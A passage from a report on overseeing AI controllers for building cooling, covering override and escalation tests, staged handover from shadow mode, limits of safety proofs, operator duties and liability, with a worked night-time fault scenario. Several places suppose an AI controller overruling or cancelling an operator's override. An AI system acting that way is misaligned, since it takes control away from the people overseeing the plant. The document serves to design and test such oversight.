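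Practice cannot prepare operators for every fault, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She also warned against staging failures of the automatic system to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The last irony she described is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least experience of failure. That spending is easier to justify in a hospital than in an office where a failure makes rooms too warm for an afternoon.

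There is little evidence that better displays help people catch faults or recover from them, though they are a popular proposal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses workshops to explore how an interface could help people monitor an AI system and intervene. Workshops can show what overseers want to see, but not whether seeing it would help them catch more faults. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of display quality on recovery from failure, but it had too few experiments to rule one out.

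Bainbridge made the more basic point that operators won't watch a screen if the computer rarely fails. They may also lose the screen in the emergency when they need it. She thought it sensible to wire the most important readings directly to a display and leave the detail to software. A mechanical gauge on the chilled-water pipe does this cheaply and also provides the second reading that exposes a faulty sensor.

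The occupant's override has a different justification, which doesn't depend on skill. People have a reasonable claim to some control over the temperature of the room they are in, even if their choices waste energy. Occupants also know best whether they are cold, as two of the complaints in the Indiana house trial showed.

Green's objection is weak against an override of this kind, as long as nobody uses the override to justify loosening the AI's limits. The override should still be restricted, because a single thermostat may serve 20 people in an open-plan office, and one person's comfortable setting can make the rest too warm. The owner can let occupants choose within a range, but shouldn't then list the thermostat as protection against a failing AI controller.

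## How override and escalation are tested before activation

An owner can count an override as protection only after someone has tested it in the building. The building industry already does this kind of testing through commissioning, in which documented tests show that a system works as specified before the owner accepts it. Commissioning is older than AI control, but most of it applies to an AI controller unchanged.

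### What ordinary commissioning covers

ASHRAE Guideline 0 sets out good practice for commissioning whole buildings, and ASHRAE Standard 202 sets the minimum requirements. The guideline's 2019 edition aligns its terms with the standard's, according to *ASHRAE Guideline 0*, a notice from the British engineering institution CIBSE.

Commissioning starts with the owner's project requirements, a document that states what the building must do. Every later test compares the building with this document, so its wording must be specific enough to test. "Operators can override the AI" is too vague. A testable version would say that an operator at the lobby screen can fix any chiller's setpoint within 30 seconds, and that the setpoint holds until the operator releases it.

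Functional performance tests then run the installed system to check that it behaves as specified. ASHRAE's *HVAC Commissioning*, a handbook chapter, calls for them to cover every sequence of operation, as well as manual, bypass, emergency and standby modes, high and low loads, and seasonal extremes. Manual override is therefore already within the scope of ordinary commissioning. The chapter also warns that recording trends can't replace manual testing. A tester can create a condition that might not occur in months of recording.

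ASHRAE wants the commissioning lead to be independent of the designers and the contractor. An AI vendor that tests its own override has the same conflict of interest as a contractor who approves their own work.

The US Army Corps of Engineers' template specification *Utility Monitoring and Control System Testing* (2021) sets a strict test procedure. The contractor writes a test plan and the government approves it. Field tests follow, each with a form that has columns for the action, the expected result and the approval. The whole system must then run for a week without failure. If it fails, the contractor repairs it and restarts the week.

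The Whole Building Design Guide publishes sample test scripts for that specification. One checks four levels of user account. A level 2 user can acknowledge an alarm but can't override a point, while a level 3 user can do both. A night technician with a level 2 login could silence a hot server room's alarm but be unable to change the setpoint. Testers should therefore use the same accounts as the night staff, because a test under the administrator's login would miss this problem.

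### When fire systems share the equipment

Two systems can pass separate tests while the connection between them doesn't work. The University of California, San Francisco's *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin #0003* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen hood with its own fire suppression. Even if the hood and the fire alarm panel each pass their tests, the panel may not receive a signal when the hood's suppression activates.

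NFPA 4, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for testing linked fire systems, requires the test plan to include a matrix of every input and the outputs it should cause. For each test, the report records where the tester simulated a condition and which systems responded. *NFPA 4, a new world of integration testing is here…*, from NFSA, the US sprinkler industry's association, describes the result as a complete end-to-end test.

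An AI controller that shares a fan with smoke control belongs in that matrix, even if it has no safety function. One row might list "smoke detector on floor 6, AI commanding the supply fan at 60%" as the input and "fan stops" as the output.

Testing the command through to the equipment matters because local devices can block it. Hauf's *Smoke Control* illustrates a damper whose own temperature sensor blocks the override from the firefighters' panel, even when the panel sends the right command.

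### A test script for override and escalation

The script below uses the supply fan from the earlier example, with the operator at priority level 8, the AI at level 10 and the schedule at level 16. The heartbeat timer allows three minutes. Except in the fire test, the time limits are examples, and each building needs its own, based on how quickly its rooms heat up.

| Test | Action | Expected response | Time limit | Evidence kept |
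|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override from the screen | Operator sets the fan to 100% while the AI commands 60% | Fan reaches 100% and stays there for three AI cycles | 30 seconds to respond (illustrative) | Value in each priority slot, measured fan speed, user name |
| Override at the equipment | Technician turns the fan's switch to "hand" with the network unplugged | Fan runs; BMS shows the override after reconnection | 10 seconds to start (illustrative) | Motor current, BMS log |
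| Loss of the AI link | Tester unplugs the cable between the AI and the BMS | BMS clears the AI's slot, fan follows the schedule, BMS raises an alarm | 4 minutes (illustrative) | Time of disconnection, slot values, alarm record |
| Loss of the cloud service | Vendor stops the decision software but leaves the on-site gateway running | Same fallback; local override and alarms still work | 15 minutes (illustrative) | Time of last valid decision, slot values, alarm record |
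| Frozen sensor | Tester holds the chilled-water reading at a believable value while the real temperature changes | BMS reports that two sensors disagree | 30 minutes (illustrative) | Both readings, handheld thermometer reading, alarm record |
| Rejected command | Tester uses the AI's account to send a setpoint outside the safety envelope | BMS blocks or limits it and logs the reason | 5 minutes (illustrative) | Requested and executed values |
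| Unanswered alarm at night | Tester triggers a critical alarm at 02:00 and the first person on call doesn't answer | System calls the second person, then starts the automatic action if nobody answers | 5 minutes per person (illustrative) | Call log, acknowledgement times, equipment response |
| Fire signal during AI control | Fire test team activates a detector while an operator override is also in force | Smoke program takes over the fan; firefighters' panel can then overrule the program | 60 seconds for fans, 75 seconds for dampers (older NFPA 92A limits) | Measured fan and damper positions, panel log |
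| Return to automatic | Operator releases the override and restores the AI | Fan changes by no more than 10 points a cycle; no forgotten override remains | 5 minutes to the first AI command (illustrative) | Slot values, fan speed trend, name of the person who restored the AI |

The cloud test checks for a fault that is harder to detect than an unplugged cable, which stops everything at once. In this fault, the gateway keeps sending a healthy heartbeat although no new decisions arrive. The test has a longer time limit because the BMS may have to rely on the age of the last command. The tester should also try to log in to the override screen during the outage, in case the login depends on the cloud service.

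To test the response to a frozen sensor, a tester can overwrite the sensor's value, which ASHRAE lists among the ordinary methods of manual testing. This checks the software but bypasses the sensor and its wiring. USACE requires the test method to be at least 50% more accurate than the sensor's specification, so checking a sensor specified to ±0.5°C needs a method accurate to ±0.25°C. Many plants would probably fail the frozen-sensor test because they have no second sensor to compare, and the owner would then know that catching this fault depends on a person.

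The fire limits come from Kidde's *Smoke Control Considerations And Sequencing*, part of a fire panel manual, and a designer needs to check them against the code edition in force locally. Smoke control that is too strong can make doors dangerously difficult to open, according to ACHR News' *How Reliable Is Your Smoke Control System*, so the fire test needs to measure the force on the stairwell doors as well as speed.

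The night alarm is the test owners are most likely to skip, because it wakes people up. Moving it to the afternoon would test a different list of recipients. A reasonable compromise is to tell on-call staff that a test is coming that month without naming the night. ASHRAE notes that some commissioning leads also test a sample of the people who attended the training. The night drill could do the same for technicians by having them find the right screen and fix the setpoint after the call arrives.

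Two more checks from the military documents suit an AI-controlled building. In one, the tester cuts a controller's power for at least three minutes and confirms that its settings have survived. If an AI is in charge, the tester should set a manual override before cutting the power, because a restart can erase it. The other is a factory test, which uses at least one of each controller model in the project. On a bench, testers can send a command that would freeze water in a real chiller.

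### From shadow mode to active mode

Most of the test script only works when the AI is in control, but the owner wants the results before giving it control. Handing over control in stages solves this problem.

The unanswered-alarm test doesn't need the AI, so it can come first. In shadow mode, where the AI's commands are only logged, testers can check that readings arrive, that the safety envelope would have blocked bad commands, and that a stopped AI raises an alarm. They can't test an override, because the AI's commands don't reach the equipment. The override and fallback tests belong in limited control, when the AI commands a few units within narrow limits while an operator is present. Full active mode adds the remaining units and unattended hours.

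In their November 2026 study, Ali and colleagues describe a hotel valve controller that had run in shadow mode on 104 units since 19 September. Two independent gates kept its commands from reaching the valves, and none of the values written to the BMS came from the AI.

The software can promote a unit to active after at least five hours in shadow if the predicted rate of violations is below 0.40. An operator can also promote it by hand. A unit loses AI control at a measured rate of 0.60. The gap between the two thresholds makes a unit less likely to switch back and forth, much as hysteresis does for an alarm.

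These thresholds look loose, because a unit with predicted violations 39% of the time would pass. The reason may be a strict definition of comfort, since control based on the hotel's records broke the comfort limits 57.4% of the time in a simulation of a single unit. Five hours is also only 60 control cycles, which could all fall between midnight and five in the morning. An owner would do better to treat the software's criteria as a minimum and let an operator decide, partly because neither criterion involves an override or an alarm.

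Shadow mode revealed several problems in the logs without affecting guests. At least 91 of the 104 units must be fan-coil units, which serve single rooms, because the hotel has only 13 larger air-handling units. The controller had never trained on fan-coil units like these, and its commands for them jumped between extremes. The fan was off in 23% of these units' cycles, although the historical data showed the fans always on. Energy readings were also missing because a meter needed repair.

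Ali and colleagues claim that the controller is fit to take control, but they say they have not shown that it improves comfort or saves energy in a real building. Showing this would require an active pilot, in which they propose running the AI and the existing control on alternate days. Their claim of fitness covers only the AI's valve decisions, not the override.

### Labelled active, commanding nothing

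The 78 mislabelled hotel units, out of 104, show how an override test can pass for the wrong reason. If a tester had read "active" on one unit's screen while the AI was sending no commands, and then set the valve by hand, the valve would have moved at once because there was no AI command to override. The form would show a pass, although the AI might still have overruled the operator once it began sending commands.

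Every override test starts by proving that the AI is in control. The tester requests a command that clearly differs from the schedule, then confirms that it appears in the AI's priority slot and that the valve follows it. After switching the AI off, the tester confirms that the slot is empty and that the valve has moved to the old rule's position, because an "off" label alone doesn't prove that the AI is off.

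Checking a few units may not be enough. ASHRAE describes commissioning leads who sample 2 to 20% of the items on contractors' checklists and require a full check if more than about 10% of the sample is deficient. A sample of ten would almost certainly have caught a fault in 78 of 104 units. If only five units had the fault, a random sample of ten would miss all five about 60% of the time. Sampling is good at finding a mistake copied everywhere, but finding a scattered fault, such as one valve that doesn't support ranked commands, requires checking every unit, which a script can do overnight.

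### A proof for a simulated building

Some researchers try to prove that a learned controller is safe instead of testing it case by case. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, certify a controller for a simulated group of eight small houses in Morocco. The controller chooses heating and cooling setpoints every ten minutes, aiming to keep every house between 20 and 26°C.

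The proof starts from a year of simulated data. For any situation inside the comfort range, it assumes that the data contains a very similar one, whose next temperature is known. The two next temperatures can then differ by no more than a buffer, *r*:

r = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997°C

Each of the four terms multiplies the largest possible difference between the two situations by how strongly that difference affects the next temperature. The terms cover the houses' current temperatures, other readings such as weather and occupancy, the controller's reaction, and outside disturbances.

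The certificate has two conditions. First, the buffer *r*, which is 0.997°C, must be smaller than 3°C, half the width of the comfort range. The published margin is the difference, 2.003°C. Second, every next temperature in the data must be at least *r* inside the range, so between 20.997 and 25.003°C. If both conditions hold, a house that starts in the range stays in it at every later step.

The 2.003°C is the slack in the first condition, not the distance that the houses keep from the limits, and a certified house may still reach 26°C. The evidence for the second condition looks incomplete. Ziadi and colleagues support it with a year of temperatures between 20 and 26°C, but the condition requires the narrower range.

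The proof also depends on estimates. The sensitivities to temperature, weather, setpoints and disturbances are the largest that appear in the data, and the true ones could be larger. The study measures how well the data covers possible situations by the greatest distance from any recorded situation to its nearest recorded neighbour. That distance can be small even when the data has a large gap. If all recorded afternoons were close to either 25 or 40°C outdoors, each would have a near neighbour, but an afternoon at 33°C would be far from all of them.

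To get the certificate, the researchers also had to retrain the controller with 99% of the weight on comfort. Before retraining, it left the comfort range in 15.4% of time steps. The 27.6% energy saving in the paper's summary comes from a different controller, which has no certificate.

Even a flawless proof of this kind would cover only the controller and the simulated houses. It assumes that the sensors are right, the commands arrive and the cooling works as it did in the data. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's validity depends on the estimates and the conditions they cover. The model contains no phone, on-call rota or technician, so the proof can't show whether an alarm will wake anyone. The proof also stops applying once somebody uses the override, because a person is then making the controller's choices. A certificate could still help reject bad controllers before shadow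 mode.

### What thirty clean tests prove

If an override works in all of 30 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for the chiller plants' handovers. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit.

| Clean tests, no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
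|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row matters because each kind of test in a script is counted separately. If a system passes each of the script's nine tests four times, the owner has 36 clean results, but only four of them concern the frozen sensor. With 29 passes and one failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the results rises to about 15%. If the tester finds and repairs the cause, the count starts again.

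It is hard to make the tests independent. Pressing the same button 30 times in an afternoon mostly repeats one test, because the network, server load and person are the same. The tests must also be representative, which 30 daytime tests by the vendor's engineer are not.

The calculation overstates the need to repeat tests for faults that occur every time, such as a switch wired to the wrong terminal or an AI that writes at the operator's priority level. One properly run test finds these. Repetition is useful for intermittent faults, such as a message that gets lost when the network is busy. It makes sense to run every row of the script once on every unit it applies to, then repeat the tests that depend on networks and people.

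The alternate-day pilot at the hotel would repeatedly test the handover from the AI to the old control, without separate trials. Ali and colleagues calculate that about four weeks would be enough to measure a 10% energy saving to within 5 percentage points, at 68% confidence. The pilot would make about 14 handovers in that time. Even if all 14 worked, the failure rate could still be as high as 19%, so four weeks would be too short to show that the handover is reliable.

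### When to test again

The commissioning literature gives only general triggers for a new round of testing. The WBDG commissioning committee mentions a change in use or ownership and operational problems. The fire rules are more specific. UCSF requires integrated testing in existing buildings when someone adds a linked system, modifies one or changes site-specific software. It's unclear whether "site-specific software" covers an AI controller's model, since the phrase usually means the programming of the fire systems. It is safer for an owner to assume that it does if the AI runs fans that smoke control also uses.

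For a repaired damper, the limited retest that the fire rules allow is enough, without repeating the whole script. Software changes need more caution because correcting one function can break another. The military rule of restarting the week-long endurance test is a better model for them.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| AI model update | Rejected command, loss of the AI link, return to automatic; a period in shadow mode first |
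| New or replaced sensor | Frozen sensor, and any fallback or alarm that uses the reading |
| New on-call rota, phone numbers or user accounts | Unanswered alarm at night; override from the screen under the new accounts |
| BMS or network change | Every test except the switch at the equipment |
| Change to a fan or damper that smoke control uses | Fire signal during AI control |
| New use of a room | The alarm's priority and time limits, then the night test |

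The rota is easy to overlook because it can go out of date without any change to the equipment. If the second person on the list leaves the company, the escalation path stops there even though every controller still works. A monthly test call to each number takes a few minutes and can reveal such gaps.

ASHRAE recommends repeating tests in the opposite season, after the building has opened. A plant that switches smoothly from AI control back to its old rules in April may struggle in August, when it has no spare cooling capacity under those rules and the rooms warm throughout the handover.

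### A controller that changes every night

One-time approval does not suit the second version of the hotel controller, because it learns every night at 02:00, making up to 10,000 small updates from the building's own records. A separate program scores the updated controller on records from Sundays that it kept out of the training data. If the updated controller passes, it replaces the old one without a restart. Nobody could run the full test script every morning, and an annual inspection like the one proposed for New York would examine only one version out of 365.

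In an early trial, Ali and colleagues replayed sixty days of data through the first version of their learning process, and its valve commands differed from the deployed controller's by 49 to 90 percentage points. They then added a term that pulls the new version towards the deployed controller's choices, and set a target of no more than five percentage points for the median difference over a four-week trial.

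They measure from one fixed version, which matters because if each night's version could differ by one point from the previous night's, the difference could reach thirty points after thirty nights without any single change looking suspicious. The Sunday scores have a weakness, because a hotel full of conference guests on a Wednesday may need quite different cooling.

Much of the approval can remain valid as the AI learns each night if the building keeps its safeguards separate from the part that learns. If an operator's command outranks the AI's in the BMS, it does so whichever version is running, and the heartbeat timer and hand switch also work with any version. The owner can then approve those parts once and retest them when they change. For the learning part, the owner approves a procedure that covers the fixed limits, the nightly checks, the largest permitted change and how to restore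 an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version needs its own test. At the hotel, this is done by copying a file, and somebody should confirm that the old version takes control afterwards.

A new software version can meet every rule and still make the override more necessary, for instance by running the plant closer to its temperature limits, which leaves the technician less time to intervene. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* lists other changes that happen without a software update, including hybrid working, reorganised offices, drifting sensors and worn equipment. The preprint argues that designers should test fallback under such changes instead of improvising after a failure. That means repeating the loss-of-link test when the building is unusually full or a chiller is out for maintenance.

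### Does the testing cost too much?

Owners use AI controllers to save money, and testing reduces those savings. Suppose the test script takes two people two days at $800 per person per day, for a total of $3,200. If a building spends $200,000 a year on cooling energy and the AI saves 9%, the rate at one of Luo and colleagues' sites, it saves $18,000 a year. The first round of tests would cost a little over two months of savings. Repeating the full script every month would cost $38,400 a year, more than twice what the AI saves.

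The WBDG committee replies that skipping commissioning also costs money, through later repairs to defects, poor operation of the building in the meantime and, in critical facilities, downtime. The committee represents people who sell commissioning and so has an interest in recommending it, but the argument is sound for a hospital or a data centre, where avoiding one outage could pay for decades of tests. The argument also supports spending the money selectively, with a full test script at activation, automatic checks of every unit after each update, and a night drill when the rota changes.

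The cost of full testing is harder to justify for a small office. If the cooling bill is $20,000 a year and the AI saves 9%, the first year's saving is $1,800, which is less than the full test script would cost. The vendor could run the difficult tests once at the factory and spread the cost across hundreds of identical installations. One technician could then check the screen override, the loss of the AI link and the alarm call on site in half a day, for about $400. If the saving wouldn't cover that, the owner is better off keeping the old rules.

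## What operators are responsible for

The owner has to write down who does what, because an override that passed every test is useless if the technician on call has no permission to use it or thinks somebody else will. Owners have little published guidance to copy.

The most detailed guidance is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC), which nine government agencies in seven countries wrote together and which one of them, NSA (2025), announced on 3 December 2025. It covers computers that control physical equipment, including building management and fire control systems. It recommends that owners set clear roles for everyone who develops, runs or uses the AI, to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident, but it doesn't say what each person in a building should do. It is also voluntary and addresses critical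 infrastructure, so an ordinary office landlord may never have heard of it.

The *Service Delivery and Operations Terms* (2026) of BrainBox AI, a supplier that Trane Technologies bought, require the customer to appoint two kinds of representative. An Authorized Business Contact can approve site visits, project plans and additional buildings, and a Platform Administrator manages user accounts and settings. Neither title establishes who may switch off the AI, so the building needs its own list of authorized people that technicians can check at any hour.

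### Before, during and after AI control

Before activation, the owner approves the limits on the AI's commands. The plant's operators should help set them, because they know which temperatures have caused trouble before. Operators also witness the tests and sign the results. The facility manager, who runs the building day to day, names who may override the AI and who may turn it back on.

*3 Non-Negotiables for Effective AI Adoption in Building Management* (2025), an article in the trade magazine *Buildings*, recommends writing procedures in advance for manual overrides, fires, odd outputs from the AI and drastic steps such as shutting down a system. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend including instructions for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system.

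While the AI is in control, the operator needs specific instructions, such as "if the two chilled-water sensors differ by more than 1°C for 15 minutes, switch the plant to the sequence of operations". Acknowledging an alarm should commit the operator to acting on it or passing it on. If the action hasn't worked by a stated time, the operator calls the next person in the escalation order, even if the cause is still unclear.

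After an override, the operator logs the reason and releases the override once the fault is gone. Someone then decides whether the AI may resume control. That decision can usually wait until morning. CISA and ASD's ACSC want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines.

The table below shows a proposed division of these duties, with the published support for each row in the last column. A remote monitoring centre is an office, often run by a contractor, where staff watch many buildings at once.

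| Who | Before activation | While the AI is in control | After an intervention | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site operator | Witnesses tests, practises the override | Checks the stated conditions, acknowledges alarms, overrides at the screen or the machine | Logs the reason, releases the override after the repair | Proposed |
| Remote monitoring centre | Proves that its staff can log in and stop the AI | Takes alarms out of hours, stops the AI, sends a technician | Logs times and actions, briefs the morning staff | Proposed |
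| Facility manager | Names who may override, writes the procedures and the rota | Approves drastic actions, takes calls that others can't resolve | Decides whether the AI may resume | Buildings recommends the procedures; the rest is proposed |
| Building owner | Approves the limits, pays for tests and cover | Keeps the rota staffed | Changes the limits or the contract if they contributed | CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend clear roles and committed leadership; the rest is proposed |
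| AI supplier | Documents what the AI can command and how to disable it | Warns customers when it learns that the AI can act wrongly | Hands over the command log, corrects the software | CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend the documentation and the warnings; the rest is proposed |
| Fire service | Reviews smoke control where local rules give it that role | Commands smoke control from its panel during a fire | Hands the equipment back to the building's staff | Fire codes establish the panel's priority; the rest varies or is proposed |

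Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will add duties for the suppliers and users of high-risk systems, but most building controllers probably won't be classed as high-risk.

This division gives the supplier no power to restart the AI, because the supplier has a commercial interest in getting it running again. Luo and colleagues' trials had a similar rule.

In a small building, one person may be the owner, the facility manager and the only operator. That person needs a deputy, or every duty in the table lapses when they go on holiday.

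### What a person needs to carry out a duty

Operators need the authority to stop the AI without the supplier's consent. BrainBox AI's *Terms of Service* describe an on-site device that sends "autonomous operating instructions" to the customer's HVAC systems. The AI may issue several more instructions while the operator waits for a support desk. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to specify in the contract when AI features can be switched off, and to give the operator control over switching them off.

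An operator with the authority to override the AI can still hesitate to do so. BrainBox AI lists manual overrides that impede optimisation among "Non-Routine Events", alongside faulty sensors and lost connections. The definition covers only events that the supplier did not cause. If the AI overheats a floor and an operator overrides it, the supplier and the customer could disagree about who caused the override. If a savings guarantee excluded all such events, the facility manager would have a reason to discourage overrides, including necessary ones. A contract can prevent this by stating that an override made in good faith never counts against the customer.

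Access means a login with the right permissions, a key to the plant room and a route to the controls that still works when the AI's route fails. Under the same terms, the Platform Administrator must stop users from sharing logins. This is sensible security, but a relief technician who covers for a sick colleague at Christmas will need their own account set up in advance.

Operators also have to practise taking over, because people who only watch automation tend to lose that skill. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including separate temperature sensors and their own senses, and teaching them what to do when the output is wrong. *Buildings* suggests workshops on navigating dashboards and following procedures. These help staff find the override button but don't teach them how to choose a chiller's setpoint, which they may have to do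 after pressing it.

Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. In *How to Turn Facilities Managers Into Advocates for Autonomous Buildings*, an opinion article in Commercial Observer, Siemens executive Delphine Clément writes that owners often have no record of where equipment is or when it was last updated. When experienced staff leave, that information can go with them. Clément presents this as a reason to buy autonomous systems, which her company sells. It is an equally good reason to write manual procedures while the people who know the plant still work there.

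Staffing nights and weekends is expensive. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If one employee averages about 35 hours a week after holidays and sickness, the post needs nearly five people. A single office can rarely afford that, so it might share a remote centre with other buildings.

Besides the cost, operators can have trouble finding qualified staff. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53% of data centre operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. More than a quarter had lost staff to competitors. The most common skills gaps were in electrical work and in junior and mid-level operations, at 38% each, followed by operations management at 35% and mechanical work at 34%. The survey is self-reported and doesn't cover offices or hospitals. But data centres have strong reasons to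 staff the night shift, and if they struggle to find people, an ordinary landlord may too.

Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) draws on another survey of data centres, in which 92% of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to significant outages. The most common error was staff failing to follow procedures, which 59% of respondents chose. Incorrect procedures were also common, so whoever wrote them may share the blame. Both findings are reasons to use short procedures that the night staff have tried out.

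Finally, operators need enough time to act. If a room overheats before a technician can arrive, as the server room described earlier does, the technician can only be responsible for checking that the automatic response worked.

### A Sunday night with nobody on site

In a hypothetical example, an office block closes at weekends and a remote monitoring centre receives its alarms. A communications room on the third floor has to stay below 32°C.

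At 01:30 on a Sunday, the sensor in the common chilled-water pipe sticks at 7°C. The AI raises the chillers' setpoint to save energy and, because the pipe reading never changes, keeps raising it to the safety envelope's limit of 11°C. The communications room is at 24°C at 02:00 and warms by 0.1°C a minute, so it will reach 32°C at 03:20 unless someone intervenes.

| Time | What happens | Room temperature |
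|---|---|---|
| 02:30 | The room reaches its alarm threshold | 27.0°C |
| 02:35 | After a five-minute delay, the alarm reaches the remote centre | 27.5°C |
| 02:40 | The centre's operator acknowledges it and sends the on-call technician, who is 40 minutes away | 28.0°C |
| 02:45 | The operator finds that the pipe sensor and the chillers' own sensors differ by 4°C, and switches the plant to the sequence of operations | 28.5°C |
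| 03:00 | Colder water reaches the room | 30.0°C |
| 03:20 | The technician arrives and checks the pipe with a handheld thermometer | Falling |

The room peaked at 30°C, and the operator acted with 20 minutes to spare after allowing for the water's travel time. Switching off the AI worked here because the old sequence uses a fixed setpoint of 7°C and the chillers' own sensors.

The operator sent the technician before diagnosing the fault. If a chiller had tripped, switching off the AI would have done nothing, and finding that out first would have delayed the technician by five minutes.

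The operator then logs the two readings and leaves the AI off with no expiry time, because the sensor is still stuck. On Monday the facility manager has a technician replace the sensor and repeat the frozen-sensor test, and then lets the AI resume.

Now suppose the contract requires the supplier's consent to stop the AI, and the supplier takes 30 minutes to call back. Although everyone follows the rules, the operator can't switch the plant over until 03:15, and colder water doesn't reach the room until 03:30. By then the room is at 33°C and has been over its limit for ten minutes.

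If the centre's account can only view the plant, nobody can act before the technician arrives at 03:20. Even if the technician switches the plant over immediately, the room reaches 33.5°C. The only difference from the case in the table is one account permission, which costs nothing to grant. A login check before activation would have shown that it was missing.

### Approving each command or supervising within limits

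In the Sunday case, nobody approved the AI's setpoints before they took effect. An owner could require approval, and an attentive operator might have asked why the water needed to be so warm. But the AI makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 4.8 hours a day, and a minute isn't long to judge a decision that may contain a dozen commands. Someone would also have to be available day and night.

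If each of the nearly five employees needed for round-the-clock cover cost $60,000 a year, the approvals would cost about $288,000 a year, 16 times the $18,000 that the AI saved in the earlier example. The operators could do other work between decisions, but they couldn't get much done in four-minute gaps. Google's data centre operators asked for the AI to have direct control for much the same reason.

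Under supervision within limits, people decide in advance which setpoints the AI may use and which conditions require an operator, and the AI acts freely within those limits. This takes less of the operator's time but requires a different kind of judgement. The operator has to know the limits, recognise faults that don't breach them and take over with little warning.

Messe Frankfurt's *When Buildings Learn, and Humans Decide* (2026) reports that facility managers at EDGE Südkreuz, an office building in Berlin, mostly supervise and step in for maintenance, calibration and exceptions. According to the article, this is because the building's occupancy is predictable, and the arrangement probably would not transfer to places with volatile or safety-critical demands. It contrasts the offices with a hospital in Abu Dhabi, where clinical and technical staff keep the final decision. These accounts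 come from public documents, which do not show that AI controls either building on its own, so they are better evidence of how managers divide their attention than of how well they supervise an AI.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change how equipment runs, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in.

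This allows a compromise: the AI makes small changes alone and requests approval for large ones. If 2% of decisions needed approval, an operator would get about six requests a day, two of them between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Starting an extra chiller or raising the water temperature by several degrees might need approval. If nobody answers, the request should lapse and the plant should keep its current settings. This catches only commands that look unusual, so the AI in the Sunday case could still have reached 11°C in half-degree steps. A limit on the total change since the last approval would catch that.

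Many operators don't yet accept even supervised control. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 71% of respondents would trust a well-trained AI to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31% would let it choose settings such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% in 2025, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. Respondents were asked what they would allow, and few of them have used AI made for data centres. Clément writes in the Commercial Observer that most organisations prefer to keep supervisory control even where full automation is possible, though she gives no figures.

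### Who should answer for the outcome?

There is a good case for holding the operator with the override responsible. That person can see the plant, can stop the AI and may be the last one able to prevent the damage. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", including when they use AI tools. Alarms would get less attention if nobody at the building had to answer for ignoring them. The supplier may be far away and can't repair the customer's sensors or cover the customer's shifts.

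One argument against blaming operators is that they didn't choose the AI's model, its limits or its priority level in the BMS, and a believable false reading may give them no reason to act. Blaming them can also let the supplier avoid responsibility, as Green argued, and leaves it with nothing to fix.

Some suppliers' terms make the customer responsible. Under BrainBox AI's *AI Enabled Services Addendum* (2026), the customer is solely responsible for reviewing all results before relying on them, whatever guardrails BrainBox provides. BrainBox also disclaims liability for the results as far as the law allows. Its April 2026 contract applies the addendum only to a group of services called ARIA, not to the AI Control service, so the addendum doesn't show who would pay for a bad chiller setpoint.

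Still, the addendum covers both AI that gives guidance or recommendations and AI that takes action, and such a clause is awkward to apply to software that acts on its own. A customer can check a chatbot's answer before using it, but checking an agent that adjusted a plant every five minutes would again require 288 reviews a day.

BrainBox AI also forbids customers to use these services where errors could reasonably be expected to cause injury or physical or financial harm. An overheated communications room costs money, so a literal reading could rule out many ordinary buildings. A customer who breaks the rule must cover the supplier's resulting losses. Siemens' *Terms of Use for the Connected Devices* are narrower, and say that the cloud service isn't designed for high-risk systems that depend on it to work. Both companies are also giving sound engineering advice, since a smoke fan or an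 operating theatre shouldn't depend on a cloud service.

A person should be held responsible for harm if they had the authority, access, practice and time to prevent it, and failed to use them. This is a fairer test than contract terms, which the technician on call never signed and which settle which company pays without establishing who could have prevented the failure.

An operator who silenced the alarm at 02:40 on the Sunday night and did nothing else would fail that test. If the operator's account could only view the plant, the facility manager who was supposed to check the account's permissions would be responsible. If the operator had to wait half an hour for the supplier's consent, the owner who agreed to that clause and the supplier who wrote it would be at fault. If the AI wrote its commands at the operator's priority level and cancelled the override five minutes later, the supplier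 or the installer should be held responsible, regardless of how many alarms the operator acknowledged.

When responsibility is divided this way, everyone can blame someone else. Owners should therefore be responsible for any duty that nobody has accepted in writing. They decided to install the AI, they keep the savings, and only they can change the contract, the rota and the limits.
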